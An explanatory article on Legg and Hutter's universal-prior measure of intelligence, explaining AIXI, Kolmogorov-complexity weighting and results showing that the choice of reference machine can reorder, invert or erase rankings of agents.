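# Universal-prior measures of intelligence: why rankings depend on the weighting, and what this means for comparing AI with humans

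## What is a universal-prior measure of intelligence?

A universal-prior measure of intelligence is a formula that gives any decision-maker, whether a person, an animal or a program, a single score for how well it does across every task a computer could set. Simple tasks count for more than complicated ones. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published the standard version between 2005 and 2007, when Legg was a doctoral student at the Swiss research institute IDSIA and Hutter was his supervisor. They called it universal intelligence and gave it the symbol Υ (upsilon). The term "universal prior" comes from statistics, where a prior assigns probabilities to possibilities before any evidence has come in. A universal prior gives every computable possibility a probability above zero.

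### One scale for people, animals and machines

Legg and Hutter (2005) argued in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* that nobody really knows what intelligence is, least of all in systems whose senses, motivations and surroundings differ greatly from ours. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they called for a single scale that could measure humans, dogs, flies, robots and chat-bots.

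Existing tests would not work across humans, animals and machines. An IQ score only places a person relative to a group whose mean is set at 100. This scale would break down if the group included machines, because some machines may outperform others by orders of magnitude and the population changes with every advance in technology. A program passes the Turing test if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. To pass, it has to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing errors, so the test measures humanness. Animal tests don't generalise easily either. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so a tester who relies on sight may underrate them. Testers also cannot explain the task to a rat.

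Legg and Hutter collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and identified what they had in common. In nearly all of them, an individual deals with an outside situation without knowing everything about it in advance, and succeeds or fails at something there. Legg and Hutter summarized this in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

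The definition deliberately leaves out reasoning, memory, language and planning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities, and a non-human system might get the same effect from capacities that humans lack. The definition also leaves out efficiency, although several researchers, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang, put limited time or resources into their definitions. Legg and Hutter reply that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not lead anyone to call it more intelligent than the human. They also accept the awkward consequence that a gigantic look-up table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it succeeded across a wide range of environments.

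### Agents, environments and reward

The first step towards a formula is to connect the three parts of the informal sentence: an agent, its environments and its goals. The agent sends an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and this repeats without end. The formal definitions ignore how the agent and the environment work inside. The agent, written π, is a rule that maps everything observed so far to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action. The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

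The agent has to learn its goal from rewards, as a dog does from treats, because instructions in words would presuppose that it understands language. The goal is therefore part of the environment, so chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments.

Legg and Hutter give the example of a game with two coins. Each round, the player guesses how many heads will come up (0, 1 or 2) and earns a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so an agent that always guesses 1 earns an average of 0.5 a round, while an agent that guesses at random earns a third. If both coins instead land heads 90 per cent of the time, guessing 2 earns an average of 0.81 a round and guessing 1 earns only 0.18. An agent that keeps count of the heads will switch to guessing 2 and do better than the one that always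 guesses 1.

### Adding up reward over time

An agent collects rewards over infinitely many rounds, so its total may be infinite. Which of two agents did better can also depend on how much early rewards count relative to later ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round with one that explores for 80 rounds, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the totals are 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at round 640 and stays ahead from then on.

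The usual way to settle this is discounting, which multiplies the reward in round i by γ to the power i, where γ is a chosen number between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Dividing the total by the sum of all these multipliers returns the result to a scale from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away counts as about 0.42, and the same reward a hundred rounds away as about 0.004. In practice, an agent with this γ plans about 20 rounds ahead. The choice of γ determines which of the two agents above scores higher. At γ = 0.95 the quick agent scores 0.90 and the explorer 0.21, but at γ = 0.999 the explorer scores 0.94 and the quick agent 0.90.

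Legg and Hutter disliked this because they wanted a single definition of intelligence, not a different one for each γ. Any fixed horizon is also too short for some tasks. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. They considered dividing the reward in round i by i squared, which makes an agent look further ahead as it gets older. They eventually dropped the discount and admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Under this rule, each environment sets the preference for early or late reward through its own schedule of rewards.

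Both devices yield a number between 0 and 1, the agent's expected total reward in one environment. This is its value there, V(π, μ).

### Why the environments need weights

"A wide range of environments" still needs a precise meaning. Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, which they think is the widest workable range. Without that restriction, the range would include environments that have no finite description, and nobody could run a test in them. The environments can still involve chance. For a series of coin tosses, a very short program can calculate that heads has a probability of one half, even though no program outputs the particular results.

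There are infinitely many computable environments, so a measure of intelligence can't take a plain average over them. Equal weights would add up to infinity if they were positive, however small, and to zero if they were all zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others, and whoever defines the measure has to choose which ones.

Legg and Hutter use Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They observe that ordinary intelligence tests already depend on it. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers for k = 1 to 4, and its next number is 58. The four numbers don't rule out 58, but it counts as wrong because the rule behind it is needlessly complicated.

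An agent in an unknown environment always has many possible rules that fit what it has seen so far. If preferring the simpler rule is intelligent, a good measure should reward agents for doing so, at least on average, and it does this when simpler environments carry more weight. The reward is only on average because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger repeatedly offers a player a $10 note and hands it over each time the player says yes. By the thirteenth offer any sensible player says yes, but this time the stranger shoots him. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer.

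Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, raises a good objection to this argument. When an agent predicts a sequence, programs are its answers, and shorter answers are better. In an intelligence test, programs are the questions, and longer programs should arguably count for more because they pose harder questions. He concedes that with infinitely many environments and a finite total weight, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero as complexity grows. But an examiner could still put most of the weight on environments of middling complexity and reduce it only beyond them. Legg and Hutter chose to give the simplest environments the most weight, which the finite total does not require.

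(Complexity and difficulty are not the same thing here, as they themselves stress. An environment can have an immensely intricate structure and still pay the full reward whatever the agent does, in which case it is complex and very easy. The weights follow complexity.)

### Measuring simplicity by program length

Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by the length of computer programs. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed table of rules and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can run any program, including programs that imitate other machines, and one can think of it here as a programming language. Its programs are strings of bits (0s and 1s), and a program's length is the number of bits it contains. The universal machine used to measure these lengths is called the reference machine.

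The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. The record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself. For an environment μ, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities.

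The weight of an environment is then 2 to the power of −K(μ), so each extra bit halves it. A 3-bit environment gets 1/8 and a 10-bit environment gets 1/1,024. If someone feeds the machine random bits by tossing a coin, the chance that the tosses spell out a particular n-bit program is likewise 2 to the power of −n. Legg and Hutter also require a machine on which no program is the beginning of a longer program, so at most one program can come up in any run of tosses. The chances of all programs therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the weights.

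Putting the pieces together gives the formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Υ is the sum, over all computable environments μ, of the agent's value in μ times the weight of μ. Since the values lie between 0 and 1 and the weights total at most 1, Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

Nobody can compute Υ exactly. Finding the shortest program for something would mean trying all the shorter candidates, some of which run for ever, and no general procedure can tell which ones. This doesn't trouble Legg and Hutter, who present Υ as a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which nobody can check in full either, but which statisticians' practical tests approximate.

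### What the formula rewards

Simple agents can be compared without computing Υ. Legg and Hutter begin with an agent that acts at random and scores low, then consider one that keeps a table of which action earned a reward after which observation. The second agent should score higher because it can exploit at least some regularity in most environments. It still fails at a trivial game that gives a reward only when the action differs from the previous one, because its table doesn't record previous actions. A version that remembers two rounds can handle this game.

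The agent may still be short-sighted. Suppose that resting at the bottom of a playground slide in round k gives a reward of 2 to the power of −(k+4), climbing gives nothing, and sliding down in the next round gives 2 to the power of −(k+1). Over two rounds, climbing and sliding earns more than five times the reward of resting, but an agent that looks only at the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the odd random move. An agent that looks two rounds ahead will climb, so its score should rise again. These comparisons are informal arguments, not proofs, but they are fairly convincing for agents this simple.

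Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, scores low. Its value in the chess environment is very high, but chess is only one environment, and it has a small weight because it is fairly complex. Deep Blue is useless in the other environments, so the simple table-keeping agent scores higher.

Legg and Hutter do not estimate how humans would score, although the measure was meant to cover both humans and machines. People should recognise the structure of very simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Legg and Hutter therefore accept that some learning algorithms might not be far behind humans, or might even be ahead.

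### How much the simple environments count

Because each extra bit halves an environment's weight, a simple environment can affect an agent's score far more than a complex one. Going from complete failure to perfection in a 10-bit environment adds 1/1,024 to the score, about as much as raising the value from 0.500 to 0.508 in a 3-bit environment.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that an agent's performance in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determines its score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. (A computer uses about 100 bits to store twelve letters of plain text.) He criticises this as a bias towards agents that do well in simple environments.

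Only finitely many environments have a length of 100 bits or fewer. Each has a weight of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the weights total at most 1, so there can be at most 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 10³⁰. Infinitely many environments are longer than 100 bits.

Alexander doesn't prove the second half of his claim, and it can't hold for the number 100 on every reference machine. If a machine requires every program to start with the same 200-bit preamble, no environment has a complexity below 100 bits. The general fact behind his remark is still true. Hibbard notes that on any machine, a finite number of environments determines an agent's whole score except for a remainder as small as one likes. This follows from the limit on the total weight, because when infinitely many positive numbers have a finite sum, finitely many of them account for all but an arbitrarily small part of it. Halving the weight with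 each extra bit would not be enough, since the number of possible programs can double with each bit and cancel out the halving.

So although the sum covers a very wide range of environments, only finitely many of them noticeably affect the score. Hibbard adds that the problem is worse if early rounds also carry most of the weight, because a few lucky first moves in very simple environments may then count for more than sound play in very hard ones. Complex environments also take longer to learn, so in the most complex ones even the best agents will earn almost nothing before discounting makes later rewards negligible.

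### The highest scorer, and the choice of machine

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, point out that Υ equals an agent's value in a single environment that mixes all the others. It is as if an examiner drew an environment at random, each with a probability equal to its weight, and let the agent play without saying which one it was. Υ is the agent's expected reward averaged over all the possible draws, so the agent with the highest possible Υ is the one that maximises expected reward in this mixture.

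AIXI is the agent that does so. It starts with every computable environment μ as a hypothesis, weighted by 2^(−K(μ)). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then considers all possible futures under the remaining hypotheses and takes the action with the highest expected reward across them. No computer can run AIXI, for the same reason that no computer can calculate K. Even if K were known, there would be far too many possible futures to search.

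AIXI came before the measure. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) traces AIXI to Ray Solomonoff, who in the 1960s worked out how to predict any sequence with a computable pattern by weighting all possible programs. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the idea from passive prediction to agents whose actions affect what happens next, and ranked agents by an "intelligence order relation" with AIXI at the top. Legg's Υ recasts that ranking as a score. AIXI's first place is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence, because Hutter designed the ranking around AIXI.

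It also comes first only on the reference machine that supplies its own weights, and the choice of machine is the one choice the formula leaves open. Every K in the sum is a program length on a particular machine. If a machine has a built-in one-symbol command for chess, chess is among its simplest environments and carries a large weight. On a machine without that command, a program has to spell out the board, the pieces and the rules, so chess carries a minute weight. Both machines are universal, and both give a valid Υ. In 2006 Legg and Hutter wrote that "we simply pick one universal Turing machine" and keep it fixed, but they didn't name one. They acknowledged that a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher, though they expected little change between simple machines as long as the agents were highly intelligent.

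## How can a change of weighting put a dolphin above a human?

Suppose that a human, a dolphin and a coding program face the same three environments. In one, the agent has to find its way around a dark pool by sound. In another it solves written puzzles, and in the last it searches a large body of code for a fault. The table gives each agent's value in each environment. The figures are pure invention, and they make every agent best at something. (Real figures would be hard to get, not least because someone would have to work out how to show a dolphin a written puzzle.)

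| Agent | Pool navigation by sound | Written puzzles | Code search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Dolphin | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coding program | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Take a reference machine on which the shortest program for pool navigation has 2 bits, the one for puzzles 1 bit and the one for code search 3 bits. The weights are then 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, and the human scores 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.5625. The coding program follows closely and the dolphin comes a distant last. Two other machines produce two other winners:

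| Program lengths in bits (pool, puzzles, code) | Human | Dolphin | Coding program | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5625 | 0.2875 | 0.5375 | Human |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.3875 | 0.4875 | 0.3625 | Dolphin |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.5000 | 0.1875 | 0.6625 | Coding program |

The agents' abilities are the same in every row, and no program length differs by more than two bits between rows. Programs for real tasks would be far longer than three bits, but adding the same number of bits to all three lengths would divide every score by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged.

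The dolphin leads the human by 0.7 in the pool and trails by 0.8 in the puzzles and 0.4 in the code search. On the machine in the top row, the dolphin's lead adds 0.7 × 1/4 = 0.175 to its relative score and its two deficits subtract 0.8 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.45, so the human is 0.275 ahead. In the middle row, the pool and the puzzles swap lengths, and therefore weights. The lead now adds 0.35 and the deficits subtract 0.25, so the dolphin is 0.1 ahead.

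The example includes only three environments, but Υ sums over all computable ones. These three take up 7/8 of the available weight, which leaves up to 1/8 for the rest. The rest could therefore erase the human's lead of 0.025 over the coding program in the top row, or the dolphin's lead of 0.1 in the middle row.

A small change to the machines closes the gap. Let 0, 10 and 110 be the complete programs for the three environments, in any order, and let every other working program begin with 111000. The probability that random coin tosses start with those six bits is 1/64, so all the other environments together weigh at most 1/64, or about 0.016. This is less than the smallest winning margin in the table, so each winner stays first however the agents do in the other environments. Each machine is still universal, because after 111000 it can run anything an ordinary machine can.

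Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, suggest that this dependence on the machine could be an advantage of Υ, since there may be many kinds of intelligence, such as "chess intelligence", and Υ could measure each one with a suitable machine. This helps an examiner who specifies which kind to measure, but not someone who wants to know whether the human or the dolphin is simply more intelligent.

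### The general rule

Take any two agents, A and B, and any environment μ in which B does better. Call B's lead there d, so that V(B, μ) − V(A, μ) = d. Now give μ a weight of at least 1 − ε, where ε (epsilon) is a small positive number, and let all the other environments together weigh at most ε. B then has the higher overall score whenever

ε < d / (1 + d).

The proof is short. In μ, B gains at least (1 − ε) · d on A. In any other environment, A can lead by at most 1, because values lie between 0 and 1. After weighting, all of A's possible leads therefore come to at most ε. So

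Υ(B) − Υ(A) ≥ (1 − ε) · d − ε = d − ε · (1 + d),

and the right-hand side is positive exactly when ε is below d / (1 + d).

For the dolphin and the human in the pool, d is 0.7 and the limit on ε is about 0.41. Any weight above 0.59 on pool navigation puts the dolphin ahead, even if the human scores perfectly on every other task and the dolphin scores zero. The human leads the coding program by 0.1 in written puzzles, so puzzles would need a weight of about 0.91 to guarantee that the human ranks higher. A lead of 0.001 would need a weight slightly above 0.999. The smaller the lead, the more weight the task needs, but enough weight on it always puts the leader ahead overall.

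These are worst-case figures. Two actual agents will usually each lead in some of the other environments, and these leads partly cancel, so a much milder weighting can be enough to reverse the ranking. In the middle row of the table, pool navigation has a weight of only 0.5.

### Why the new weighting still counts as universal

Putting 99 per cent of the weight on one environment sounds like something the definition should forbid. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define a universal prior as any weighting that gives every environment in their class a weight above zero, with a total of at most 1. The definition sets no upper limit on a single environment's share. (Their class is slightly wider than the one in the original measure, since it also includes environments that may break off partway.)

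Their Lemma 1 shifts the weight by multiplying all the weights of any universal prior by ε and then adding 1 − ε to the weight of the favoured environment. Every positive weight stays positive, and the new total is at most ε + (1 − ε) = 1. The lemma requires that a program can approximate the original weights from below ever more closely, that ε and 1 − ε are ratios of whole numbers, and that the favoured environment belongs to the class. The reversal rule still applies under these conditions, because there is always a suitable ε between 0 and d / (1 + d).

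The lemma is about weightings, whereas Legg and Hutter obtain their weights from program lengths on a machine. Hibbard had already shown how to build such a machine. To favour an environment μ, he starts with an ordinary universal machine, picks a whole number n, and makes a new machine with these rules:

- The one-bit program 1 computes μ.
- A program that starts with at least one and at most n zeros, followed by a 1, runs for ever without producing anything.
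- If a program starts with n + 1 zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would.

The favoured environment, μ, now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2. Programs for all other environments must begin with the opening zeros, so the combined weight of those environments is at most 2 to the power of −(n + 1), which we can make as small as we like by increasing n. By Hibbard's Proposition 1, every agent's score is at least half its value in μ, and exceeds that half by less than a margin we can choose in advance.

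For the dolphin, n = 1 is enough. On the new machine, the program 1 stands for pool navigation, and every program from the old machine gets two zeros in front. The dolphin's lead in the pool then counts for 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35. The human can gain at most 1/4 from all the other environments combined, so the dolphin ranks first however well the human does in them.

The favoured environment has a weight of 1/2 here, not 1 − ε, because no environment can get more than 1/2 when only its shortest program counts. The order depends on its share of the total weight, which can come as close to 100 per cent as one likes. Leike and Hutter also use weights that count every program for an environment, so its weight is the chance that random coin tosses produce one of them. Hibbard mentions that the idle programs on his machine could also compute μ. If they do, the coin-toss weight of μ is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8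 and so on, which comes to 0.999 for n = 9.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) concluded that, with a suitable choice of machine, any single environment can determine every agent's intelligence almost completely. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's 2007 claim that Υ "does not depend on any subjective criteria". The claim holds once the machine is fixed, because no judge then has to score the agents. But someone has to choose the machine, and that choice can decide the result. By 2015, Hutter and Leike were calling the score "entirely subjective".

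### Lifting a chosen agent to nearly 1

The reversal rule needs an environment in which B outscores the other agent. Such an environment can be built for any agent B whose rule is deterministic and computable. The environment runs a copy of B's rule alongside the agent being tested. It gives a reward of 1 in every round as long as the tested agent has done exactly what the copy would have done, and 0 forever after the first difference.

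The chosen agent has a value of 1 in this environment. If the environment gets a weight of 1 − ε, the agent's overall score is at least 1 − ε, however badly it does everywhere else. The chosen agent could repeat the same action forever. An agent that departs from this routine in the first round earns nothing in the favoured environment and scores at most ε overall. An agent that departs later keeps the rewards it has already collected. With the discount γ = 0.95, an agent that follows the routine for 20 rounds and then departs earns about 0.64 in the favoured environment.

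Leike and Hutter's Corollary 15 is a similar result. For any computable agent and any margin, however small, some universal prior puts the agent within that margin of the best possible score. In their example, an agent that does nothing scores as almost maximally intelligent. Their proof is different and uses what they call a dogmatic prior, which heavily weights environments where any departure from the chosen agent's behaviour brings zero reward for ever. The environment with the built-in copy gives the same result more directly, since no agent can score above 1.

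Both arguments require a computable agent. Nobody has shown that humans are computable, and people don't always react the same way to the same situation, so the copying environment does not apply to them directly. Discounting makes this requirement less restrictive, at least for deterministic agents. Leike and Hutter prove that if two agents act alike for the first k rounds, their scores can differ by at most the discounted share of the later rounds, which is less than 0.006 at γ = 0.95 and k = 100. A computer can store a deterministic agent's actions for 100 rounds in a finite table, even if no program could follow the agent's rule forever, so some computable agent scores within 0.006 of it.

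For the same reason, a table of AIXI's first 100 actions in every possible situation would score within 0.006 of AIXI, which is at the top of the scale. The table can't be built in practice. It would need about 10³⁰ entries even if the agent could receive only two different combinations of observation and reward, and nobody can compute what they should be.

### Pushing AIXI to nearly 0

Under weights other than its own, AIXI can do about as badly as any agent can. Leike and Hutter show this in Corollary 14 with a very simple environment. AIXI has to choose its first action before it has observed anything, and in this environment that action leads to "hell", a reward of 0 in every round, while any other first action leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 in every round. If this environment has a weight of 1 − ε, AIXI scores at most ε, and any agent that always opens with a different action scores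 at least 1 − ε.

A computable environment can trap AIXI, even though no computer can run AIXI, because the environment only has to encode one of AIXI's actions. If there are two possible actions, one environment can punish the first and another can punish the second. Both are easy to program, and one of them traps AIXI, though we don't need to know which one for the proof to hold.

This result requires only that the agent have at least two actions to choose from, and that AIXI keep its old weights while the examiner uses new ones. An AIXI rebuilt for the examiner's weights would start with the other action and rank first again. AIXI's score can be nearly 0 but never exactly 0, because every universal prior assigns some weight to an environment that gives a reward of 1 in every round whatever the agent does. It also assigns some weight to an environment that always gives 0, so every score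 lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Leike and Hutter point out that with ε = 0.001, every deterministic agent scores either more than 0.999 or less than 0.001, depending entirely on its first move. Such a scale is no use for telling a clever agent from a stupid one.

This failure doesn't show that AIXI is stupid, because AIXI has no information when it makes the fatal choice, and an agent that opened differently would fail in the mirror-image environment. The examiner saw AIXI's move first and then chose a weighting that counts against it. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* made the related point that whatever programming language AIXI starts from, some mixture of environments will defeat it, so an adversary who picks the environment second can always win.

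Hibbard sketched a longer version of the trap in 2008. His environment contains a finite table of what AIXI might do during the first n rounds, and it gives AIXI a reward of 0 and a chosen rival a reward of 1 in each of those rounds. If most of the time weight falls there, the rival can rank above AIXI under a machine of the kind in his Proposition 1. Leike and Hutter need only one round, because their environment makes the first move irreversible.

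### A weighting under which everyone ties

A universal prior can also erase all differences between agents. Leike and Hutter prove this in Theorem 6 for agents with a finite lifetime, which means that rewards after some round m don't count.

In the simplest case, m = 1 and there are two actions, 0 and 1. Suppose some program describes an environment that rewards action 1 but not action 0. Leike and Hutter's machine puts one extra bit in front of every program. If the bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the program unchanged, and if it is 1, the machine swaps the two actions first. Both versions have the same length and therefore the same weight. An agent that chooses 1 is rewarded in one version and an agent that chooses 0 is rewarded in the other, so their scores are equal.

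For a lifetime of m rounds, the machine reads m extra bits and uses one in each round. Whatever the agent does, the program receives actions as random as coin tosses, so the agent cannot influence its expected reward. Every agent is therefore optimal, including AIXI and its exact opposite. The proof also works with more than two actions if each extra symbol shifts the action some number of places around a circle instead of swapping a pair.

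The theorem depends on the finite lifetime and on a machine designed for that lifetime. If the agents live longer than m rounds and the machine stays the same, their actions after round m have effects, so the tie can break. With endless discounted rewards, the machine still keeps all scores close together, because the first m rounds contribute the same amount for every agent. At γ = 0.95 and m = 100, no two agents' scores can differ by more than 0.006.

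In 2008, Hibbard had asked for a machine that would give all agents nearly the same score. He had found an exact tie in a finite setting, where each environment has a limited number of internal states and can never return to an earlier one. If all such environments with the same number of states have the same weight, every agent gets the plain average of the possible rewards. Every environment that gives a high reward for some action in some state has a twin that gives a low reward there and is otherwise identical. Since the agent can pass through that state only once, it cannot tell from what it has seen which twin it is in. Hibbard couldn't extend the result to Υ, because Υ counts each behaviour only once, however many programs produce it. Leike and Hutter's tie uses the coin-toss weights, which count all the programs.

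### Why no pair of agents is safe

An agent would rank above its rival under any universal prior if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. This relation is called dominance, and an option is Pareto optimal if nothing dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, whichever machine is used. However, Theorem 18 in the 2015 paper shows that every other agent is Pareto optimal too, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from them.

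The proof uses an environment that rewards a chosen agent for doing what it would do anyway. Suppose two deterministic agents, A and B, first act differently after the same history in round k. To favour B, the environment replays the observations and rewards that led up to round k, so both agents behave identically until then. If the agent then does what B would do, it gets a reward of 1 in that round and every later one. Otherwise it gets 0 in all of those rounds. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It needs to store only a finite history and one action, so it is computable even when the agents are not.

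B's lead in this environment is the share of the total discounted reward that comes from round k onwards. If the agents first differ in round 10 and γ is 0.95, the lead is about 0.63, and the reversal rule puts B first once the environment has a weight of 0.62. If they first differ in round 100, the lead is only 0.006 and the weight has to be above 0.994. An environment that rewards A's action instead can put A first.

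For any two agents that behave differently, either can rank above the other, depending on the universal prior. This is true even of AIXI and the table-keeping agent in Legg and Hutter's examples, although it seemed obvious which was more intelligent.

The construction fails only in narrow cases. It requires that the agents differ after a history both could produce, and that some reward from that round onwards still counts. If they differ only in situations that neither would reach, they earn the same in every environment and tie under every weighting. For humans and animals, whose choices vary, the construction needs a small change. The environment can reward an action that one of them takes more often than the other in the same situation. The lead is then smaller, in proportion to the difference in frequency and the chance of reaching that situation.

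Alexander doubted that anyone would prove much of interest about the structure of Υ. He argued that any such property would either depend on the particular choices in the definition or be general enough to hold under all of them, and therefore weak. For rankings, he was more right than he may have expected, because no strict ranking holds under every universal prior.

Removing infinite or exotic environments would not change this. Leike and Hutter note that the buddy environment has only finitely many internal states, so their theorem also holds for much smaller collections, as long as they include the buddy environments. But with a short list of tasks, some rankings can hold under every weighting. If the three agents at the start faced only written puzzles and code search, the human and the coding program would each beat the dolphin at both tasks, so no weighting could put the dolphin first.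 The order of the human and the coding program would still depend on the weights, because each leads in one task.

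## Why does the invariance theorem not protect the ranking?

Kolmogorov complexity has always depended on the choice of machine, and specialists have a standard reason for not worrying about it. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice can matter. For any two universal machines, there is a fixed number of bits, c, such that for every object x

K_new(x) ≤ K_old(x) + c.

The theorem holds because the new machine is universal, so it can run a compiler of length c that imitates the old machine. Putting this compiler in front of the old machine's shortest program for x gives a program for x on the new machine that is c bits longer, and the same compiler works for every x. A second compiler, which runs the new machine's programs on the old machine, gives a limit in the other direction.

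The theorem doesn't limit the size of c. Suppose the old machine has a 1-bit command for chess, while the shortest chess program on the new machine takes 5,000 bits. Then c must be at least 4,999, because the compiler has to supply the rules of chess. The compiler also has to supply anything else that is built into the old machine but missing from the new one.

The constant in the theorem is usually harmless for compression. If the shortest description of a large archive has a billion bits, a compiler of 10,000 bits changes that length by at most 0.001 per cent. But when descriptions are short, the constant can be larger than the complexity itself. The theorem's guarantee is therefore weakest for the simplest environments, which largely determine Υ.

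### Why prediction survives a bad machine

The theorem also limits how much the choice of machine matters for Solomonoff's method of prediction, which weights all programs that could have produced the data so far. Leike and Hutter point out that the method's number of errors on a computable sequence with no randomness is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine can therefore raise this limit only by a fixed amount, even if the sequence never ends.

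*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives a version of this limit that also covers chance. It measures error in bits of surprise. An event that the predictor gave a probability of 1/2 adds one bit, and an event it gave 1/1,024 adds ten. If a ten-bit prefix makes the reference machine imitate a rival predictor, Solomonoff's method gives any sequence at least 1/1,024 of the rival's probability. Its total surprise is therefore at most ten bits higher than the rival's, which over 10,000 symbols averages at most 0.001 bits per symbol.

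The invariance theorem gives a strong guarantee, as *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026) shows by comparing a fair coin with one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The biased coin is about 400 million times as likely to produce 1,000 heads in a row, and the ratio grows with every further head. For Solomonoff predictors on two universal machines, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the same string stays within two fixed limits, however long the string is.

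The guarantee barely constrains predictions for short sequences. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) imagines a machine on which ten zeros followed by endless ones is simpler than endless zeros. After ten zeros, a predictor that uses this machine may expect a one. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), for any short sequence and any finite continuation, some machine predicts that continuation. The treatise recommends putting existing knowledge, ideally all of science, before the sequence so that the data are never short.

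Neth accepts that Solomonoff predictors on different machines come to agree as data accumulate, but doubts that this helps in practice, because nobody can compute these predictors and their computable approximations do not always converge. So even for prediction, this agreement offers limited reassurance outside the ideal case.

A predictor can even use data to choose its reference machine. Young describes a predictor that starts with some weight on every universal machine and shifts it towards the machines that predicted past examples well. Young shows that this amounts to an ordinary Solomonoff predictor replacing its reference machine as it sees more examples. Υ has no comparable step. The examiner fixes the weights before the agents act, and nothing in the test can show that another machine would have been right.

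### What ten bits do to a score

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so adding a constant to K divides the weight by a constant factor. With a ten-bit compiler, a 3-bit environment can become a 13-bit one, and its weight falls from 1/8 to 1/8,192, a factor of 1,024. The same factor appears in the prediction example, but there the ten bits count only once, so their effect per symbol shrinks as the sequence grows. The intelligence score is a single weighted sum with no growing body of data, so the factor's effect does not shrink.

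The two compiler lengths show how large a lead must be to survive any such change. Let c₁ be the length of the compiler that runs old programs on the new machine, and c₂ the length of the one that runs new programs on the old machine. Suppose agent A is ahead of agent B on the old machine. In the worst case for A, every environment where A earns its rewards loses weight by a factor of 2^(c₁), and every environment where B earns its rewards gains weight by a factor of 2^(c₂). So

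Υ_new(A) ≥ Υ_old(A) / 2^(c₁) and Υ_new(B) ≤ Υ_old(B) · 2^(c₂).

From the two scores alone, the theorem therefore guarantees that A stays ahead only if

Υ_old(A) / Υ_old(B) > 2^(c₁ + c₂).

In the three-agent example, the human scored 0.5625 and the dolphin 0.2875, a ratio of 1.96. Even if the two compilers had a combined length of only one bit, the guarantee would require a ratio above 2, so it doesn't cover this ranking.

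The human can stay ahead even when the bound no longer guarantees it. The bound is too pessimistic because it is calculated as if the two agents never earned rewards in the same environment. A sharper bound compares only the agents' leads over each other. On the original machine, the human's leads in puzzles and code search have a weighted total of 0.45, and the dolphin's lead in the pool has a weighted total of 0.175. The ratio is 2.57, so if only these three environments count, the human would stay ahead after a relative shift of one bit. Staying ahead after any two-bit shift would require a ratio above 4. The machine that put the dolphin first made the pool one bit shorter and the puzzles one bit longer, a relative shift of two bits.

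Real compilers are much longer. An interpreter that fits into 1,000 characters of plain text takes 8,000 bits, and 2^8,000 has more than 2,400 digits. On an ordinary machine, the ratio between two agents' scores can't be anywhere near that large. Every agent earns the full reward in the environment that always gives a reward of 1, so if the shortest program for that environment has h bits, every score is at least 2^(−h). No score exceeds 1, so the ratio between two scores is at most 2^h. h is small because a program that always gives a reward of 1 is very short in any ordinary language.

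The sharper version has a similar limit. Suppose two deterministic agents, A and B, make different first moves. An environment can give a reward of 1 forever after B's first move and 0 forever after any other, so B has a lead of 1. If the environment's program has k bits, B's weighted leads total at least 2^(−k), while A's total at most 1. The ratio of A's total to B's is therefore at most 2^k, and compilers with a combined length of k bits are enough to remove the guarantee. This program is also short, since it only has to check one move.

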